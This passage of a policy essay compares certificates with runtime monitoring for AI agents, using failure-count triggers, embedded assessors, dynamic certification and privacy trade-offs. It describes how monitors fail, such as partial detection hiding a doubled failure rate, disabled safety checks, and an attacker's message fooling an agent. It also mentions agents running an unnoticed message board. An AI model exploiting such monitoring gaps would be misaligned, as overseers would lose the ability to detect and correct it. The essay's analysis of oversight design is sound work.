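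The withdrawal shows that a government can remove a leading model from the market after release, at least when the developer runs it on its own servers. The government couldn't have recalled the model's weights if Anthropic had already published them. Export controls were enough to remove the model, so a government doesn't need a certificate to do this.

A certificate with stated conditions would have made the decision easier to judge, because outsiders could have asked which condition Anthropic's models had breached and what the company had to do to get them back. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework. Without published criteria, other developers can't easily know what would trigger a similar order, and the public can't easily tell a well-founded intervention from an arbitrary one. There can be good reasons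 to keep some evidence secret, such as details of a dangerous capability, but they don't apply to the general standard.

A 19-day withdrawal is also expensive for customers who have built products on a model. That risk gives them a reason to keep a second supplier. If they did, future withdrawals would be less disruptive, and so easier for a government to order.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

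In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

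This should improve on METR's earlier inspections, which covered a single month. People who are in the building every week can follow a problem as it develops. In the summer of 2026, one OpenAI team knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders handling the later alert did not. An assessor who talked to both might have connected the alert to the message board, although six people can't follow everything at a company of that size.

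The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave. METR has only the access that Anthropic chose to grant. Its main power is to publish, which helps only if customers, investors or governments react. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the assessors provide oversight, and the company keeps control.

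Scope also limits an assessment, as it limited METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Readers of a future report will need to know what the assessors weren't allowed to examine and whether a company asked for a delay.

### Certificates that can shrink or lapse

Several researchers want to make permission to operate depend on what happens after release. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) proposes "dynamic certification", in which a system first gets permission for a narrow set of uses. The certifier then widens or narrows that permission depending on how well the system performs. Its example is a drone that is first allowed to fly over the countryside in daytime, and later at night or over towns.

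The testing also happens in stages. Designers begin with formal models and simulations, then move to controlled real settings where they create situations in which the system is likely to fail. The system enters ordinary use only after these tests, and under close monitoring. Bakirtzis and colleagues think "deploy and monitor" on its own is likely to cause repeated failures.

Under this approach, the email agent might spend a month only drafting replies, then be allowed to send them inside the company, and finally be allowed to send attachments to outsiders. This limits the damage from an early mistake. But good behaviour at one stage is weak evidence of good behaviour at the next if that stage brings new opportunities for harm.

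*AI Deployment Authorisation*, by Daniel Djan Saparning, describes a more automated scheme that so far exists only as a blueprint. A system is scored from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and ease of auditing, and must reach the threshold on each. With a threshold of 80, a system with four scores of 95 and a 60 for human control would fail, even though its average is 88. In safety-critical settings, the lower end of each score's uncertainty range must also reach the threshold.

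The certificate is a digitally signed file with an expiry date. A hospital's software could check it before running the system, much as a web browser checks a website's certificate. If a score later falls below its threshold, the authorisation lapses automatically.

The blueprint relies heavily on cryptographic fingerprints of the evidence, which reveal whether anyone has altered a document since the assessment. These prevent some kinds of fraud, but the blueprint goes too far in suggesting that they expose fake audits. A test report that was false when filed has a valid fingerprint, so someone independent still has to repeat some of the tests. Automatic suspension also needs a fallback for systems that people can't do without.

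Papakonstantinou and colleagues focus more on who does the certifying. They want a third party with no conflict of interest to assess the whole product in use, including whether it benefits people, and to award higher tiers for stronger evidence. They expect buyers to drive adoption by demanding the certificate, as happened with SOC 2, a voluntary standard for handling customer data that became nearly compulsory once large companies required it of suppliers. A related Connecticut law, signed in June 2026, created a pilot programme for independent organisations that check whether AI systems meet safety objectives set by the state.

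The most detailed proposal for using operating data, *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), updates part of a system's safety case as results come in. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The software can first run in "shadow mode", where it makes decisions that nobody acts on, so engineers can count its errors without putting anyone at risk.

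The method keeps a separate record for each kind of situation, because a single overall failure rate can hide a serious problem. Suppose the email agent fails 10 times in 100,000 uses, exactly the rate its certificate allows:

| Situation | Uses | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very long memory | 2,000 | 8 | 1 in 250 |
| All other uses | 98,000 | 2 | 1 in 49,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

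The agent's overall failure rate looks acceptable, but it fails 40 times as often as the certificate allows when its memory is very long. A certifier could withdraw permission for those uses and keep it for the rest. If it isn't clear which situation applied, the method divides the evidence between the possible situations according to how likely each one is. A failure that was 70% likely to have happened in the rain counts as 0.7 of a failure in rain and 0.3 of a failure in dry weather.

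The method also tracks how much evidence each record contains. With two possible outcomes, safe and unsafe, the usual formula is:

uncertainty = 2 / (number of observations + 2)

This gives 20% after eight uses and 1% after 198. The 1% measures how much the estimate still depends on the starting assumption, not the chance of being wrong about safety. By the rule of three, 198 uses without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%. If the starting assumption is an even chance of failure, it takes about 10,000 uses without a failure in one situation to bring the estimated rate down to 1 in 10,000. With 50 situations, the total would be about 500,000, or much more if some situations are rare.

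The schemes differ most in how clearly they specify a trigger:

| Scheme | Evidence that suspends or narrows permission | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU certificate from a notified body | The system no longer meets the Act's requirements and the provider hasn't fixed it in time | The notified body, subject to appeal |
| Dynamic certification (Bakirtzis and colleagues) | Worse performance or a new risk, with no numerical threshold | Regulators or other independent experts |
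| *AI Deployment Authorisation* | A serious incident, faulty evidence, a change beyond the approved scope, new thresholds or a low score | Regulators, insurers or infrastructure operators, and sometimes software |
| Independent certification (Papakonstantinou and colleagues) | Continuing evidence from use, with no stated trigger | Presumably the independent certifier |
| Updated safety case (Herd and colleagues) | A failure estimate for each situation, with no stated trigger | Not specified |

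When several bodies can each revoke a certificate, a company has a harder time winning them all over, but the most cautious body sets the standard. An insurer that wants to avoid a claim might suspend a useful medical system on thin evidence, because it pays for accidents but not for harm to patients who go without the system.

### Twenty failures where the certificate predicts ten

A numerical trigger isn't hard to design, and it would fill the gap that Levy and Perl left when they proposed using a certified failure rate as the baseline for a monitor. Suppose the email agent's certificate claims at most 1 failure in 10,000 uses. In 100,000 uses, an agent exactly at that limit should fail about 10 times. The count will vary by chance. If failures are independent, the probability of seeing exactly k of them follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events:

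P(k failures) = e⁻¹⁰ × 10ᵏ / k!

If the certificate's claim is correct, the probability of 20 or more failures is about 0.35%. So if the certifier sees 20 failures, either something very unlikely has happened or the claim is wrong. Suspending the certificate at 20 failures looks reasonable for a single check.

Repeated checks make it much more likely that an agent will lose its certificate by chance. If an agent that exactly meets its certificate handles 100,000 emails a day, it has a 0.35% chance of reaching 20 failures on any given day. If the certifier checks every day, the probability that this happens at least once in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0035)³⁶⁵, or about 72%. Most such agents would therefore lose their certificates within a year, even though they had not got worse.

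To keep that risk below 5% a year, the certifier has to raise the daily limit to 24 failures, which gives the agent about a 4% chance of a wrongful suspension over the year. The higher limit makes the test slower to catch a real problem. If the failure rate doubles, the agent has about a 53% chance of reaching 20 failures on a given day but only a 21% chance of reaching 24, so detection takes nearly five days on average instead of about two. That delay seems acceptable for avoiding so many false suspensions, unless each failure is very harmful. A certifier could also use two limits, with a review at 16 failures and suspension at 24. An agent exactly at its certified rate would face about 18 reviews a year. Singh's monitor, which limits the false alarm rate over a whole run, is a more sophisticated solution to the same problem.

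All this assumes that somebody sees every failure. If the monitor catches only half of them, an agent whose failure rate has doubled looks exactly like one that meets its certificate:

| True failures expected in 100,000 uses | Share the monitor catches | Failures recorded on average | Chance of recording 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 0.35% |
| 20 | 100% | 20 | 53% |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 0.35% |
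| 30 | 50% | 15 | 12% |

The certifier can correct for this if it knows the detection rate. An agent that meets its certificate should then produce about five recorded failures in each batch of 100,000 uses, with about a 0.5% chance of 12 or more. But the corrected rule would have only a 30% chance of catching a doubled failure rate in each batch, because fewer recorded failures provide less evidence.

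A rule based on recorded failures also rewards bad monitoring. If a vendor improved its monitor from catching half of failures to catching all of them, its recorded failures would double and it might lose its certificate. The certificate should therefore depend on an estimate of true failures, based on a detection rate that an outsider measures by planting test cases. Somebody also has to confirm each alarm before it counts, because a false alarm rate of 0.1% would add about 100 false failures to every 100,000 uses.

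Failures aren't always independent. An attacker who finds one message that fools the agent could cause 20 failures in an hour. The calculation would then be invalid, but suspending the agent would still be the right response. A count is the wrong trigger for the worst harms, such as a payroll leak, because a single one should be enough for suspension. A sensible certificate would name a few events that suspend it immediately and use the count for everything else.

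### What a fixed decision point is worth

The best institutional argument for certification is that it gives outsiders a definite moment to refuse. Before release, no customer depends on the product, and the developer has to persuade the certifier. After release, whoever wants to withdraw it usually has to make the case, while customers complain and the company loses money. The FAA's delay in grounding the 737 MAX shows how hard withdrawing a product can be, even for a regulator with full legal powers.

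Refusing a certificate before release is still hard. The developer may have spent heavily on training, and a rival's release can make each week of delay expensive. The certifier will feel some of that pressure too, especially if it is paid by the developer. A certificate required only at release also does little about a model that is already dangerous during internal use.

A certificate gives the public a clear record of who approved what, when, and against which criteria. If an AI agent leaks a payroll file, a court can ask whether the vendor met those criteria and whether the customer kept the agent within its approved operating limits. Monitoring logs contain far more information, but they are usually private, and their owner chooses what to release.

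The common objection is that certificates create false confidence, because buyers may take "certified" to mean "safe" regardless of the small print. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. This result supports both the case for certificates and the objection to them, because people who can't judge a product themselves gain the most from a trustworthy label but are also the least able to notice when a label is worthless.

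Certification can also encourage companies to do only what the test requires. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe this as a minimum standard that ends up as the goal, and they propose several tiers so that a better product can earn a better label. An expiry date and a plainly worded failure rate, such as "at most 1 failure in 10,000 emails, valid until March", would also make a certificate harder to misread than a badge.

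### Who watches the firm that runs the monitor

Runtime control can act on what a system is doing now, which no certificate can do. Its main institutional weakness is that the firm responsible for stopping the system usually profits from it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* gives the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car seem overly cautious compared with its competitors.

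One option is to give control to someone with different incentives from the developer, such as the company that buys an email agent or the bank that handles the agent's payments. The options are weaker for dangers inside the developer, where no customer is involved. Embedded assessors can report that a monitor is switched off, and a law could require developers to pause after certain alarms and make it an offence to disable the monitor without telling a regulator.

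Certification isn't automatically more independent than runtime control. Under the EU Act, a biometrics provider that needs a notified body can normally choose which one to use, so assessors have a reason to become known as lenient. The July amendment partly fixes this for products the AI Office supervises. The Commission now entrusts their assessment to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays but no longer chooses the assessor. This covers few products for now because most listed uses don't require an outside assessment.

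### Cost and privacy

A certificate costs roughly the same whether a product has a hundred users or a hundred million, but the developer pays again for each major version. Monitoring costs grow with use. A small vendor with a stable product may therefore find certification cheaper per update but expensive per customer, while a company that updates a popular model every two months may prefer a monitor that keeps working from one version to the next, provided someone rechecks it.

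Monitoring now needs much less computing than it did, as with Anthropic's newer classifiers, so people are often the main expense. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that basic certification can also be cheap, because the leading developers already produce most of the evidence and certifiers only have to standardise and verify it. This is plausible for large developers but less so for a ten-person firm that sells an email agent. When a company has broken the rules, the AI Office can now reclaim the full cost of its supervision and enforcement, which moves some of the public cost onto the companies that cause it.

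Privacy is harder to protect in monitoring than in testing. Testers can use invented files, but a monitor has to read real emails, including medical details, complaints about managers and messages to lawyers. The stored logs of what the agent read then become a target for thieves, who might find in them a payroll file they couldn't get from the agent.

Operators can reduce the exposure considerably by running the monitor on the customer's own servers, keeping only its scores and the cases it flagged, and deleting those after a fixed period. Outsiders can often work with counts, since the suspension rule above depends only on the number of uses, the number of confirmed failures and the results of planted cases.

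But outsiders can't check those counts without seeing at least some of the records behind them. A similar conflict arises in the amended EU Act's rules on testing for bias. Providers may use sensitive personal data for these tests only under strict conditions, which include deleting the data afterwards and giving no other party access to it. These conditions protect people well, but if applied to monitoring logs, they would also stop an independent assessor from checking whether the provider had counted its failures honestly. A workable compromise might let assessors inspect a small random sample on the provider's premises without taking copies. The assessors would see some users' messages, but people outside the company could trust the count.
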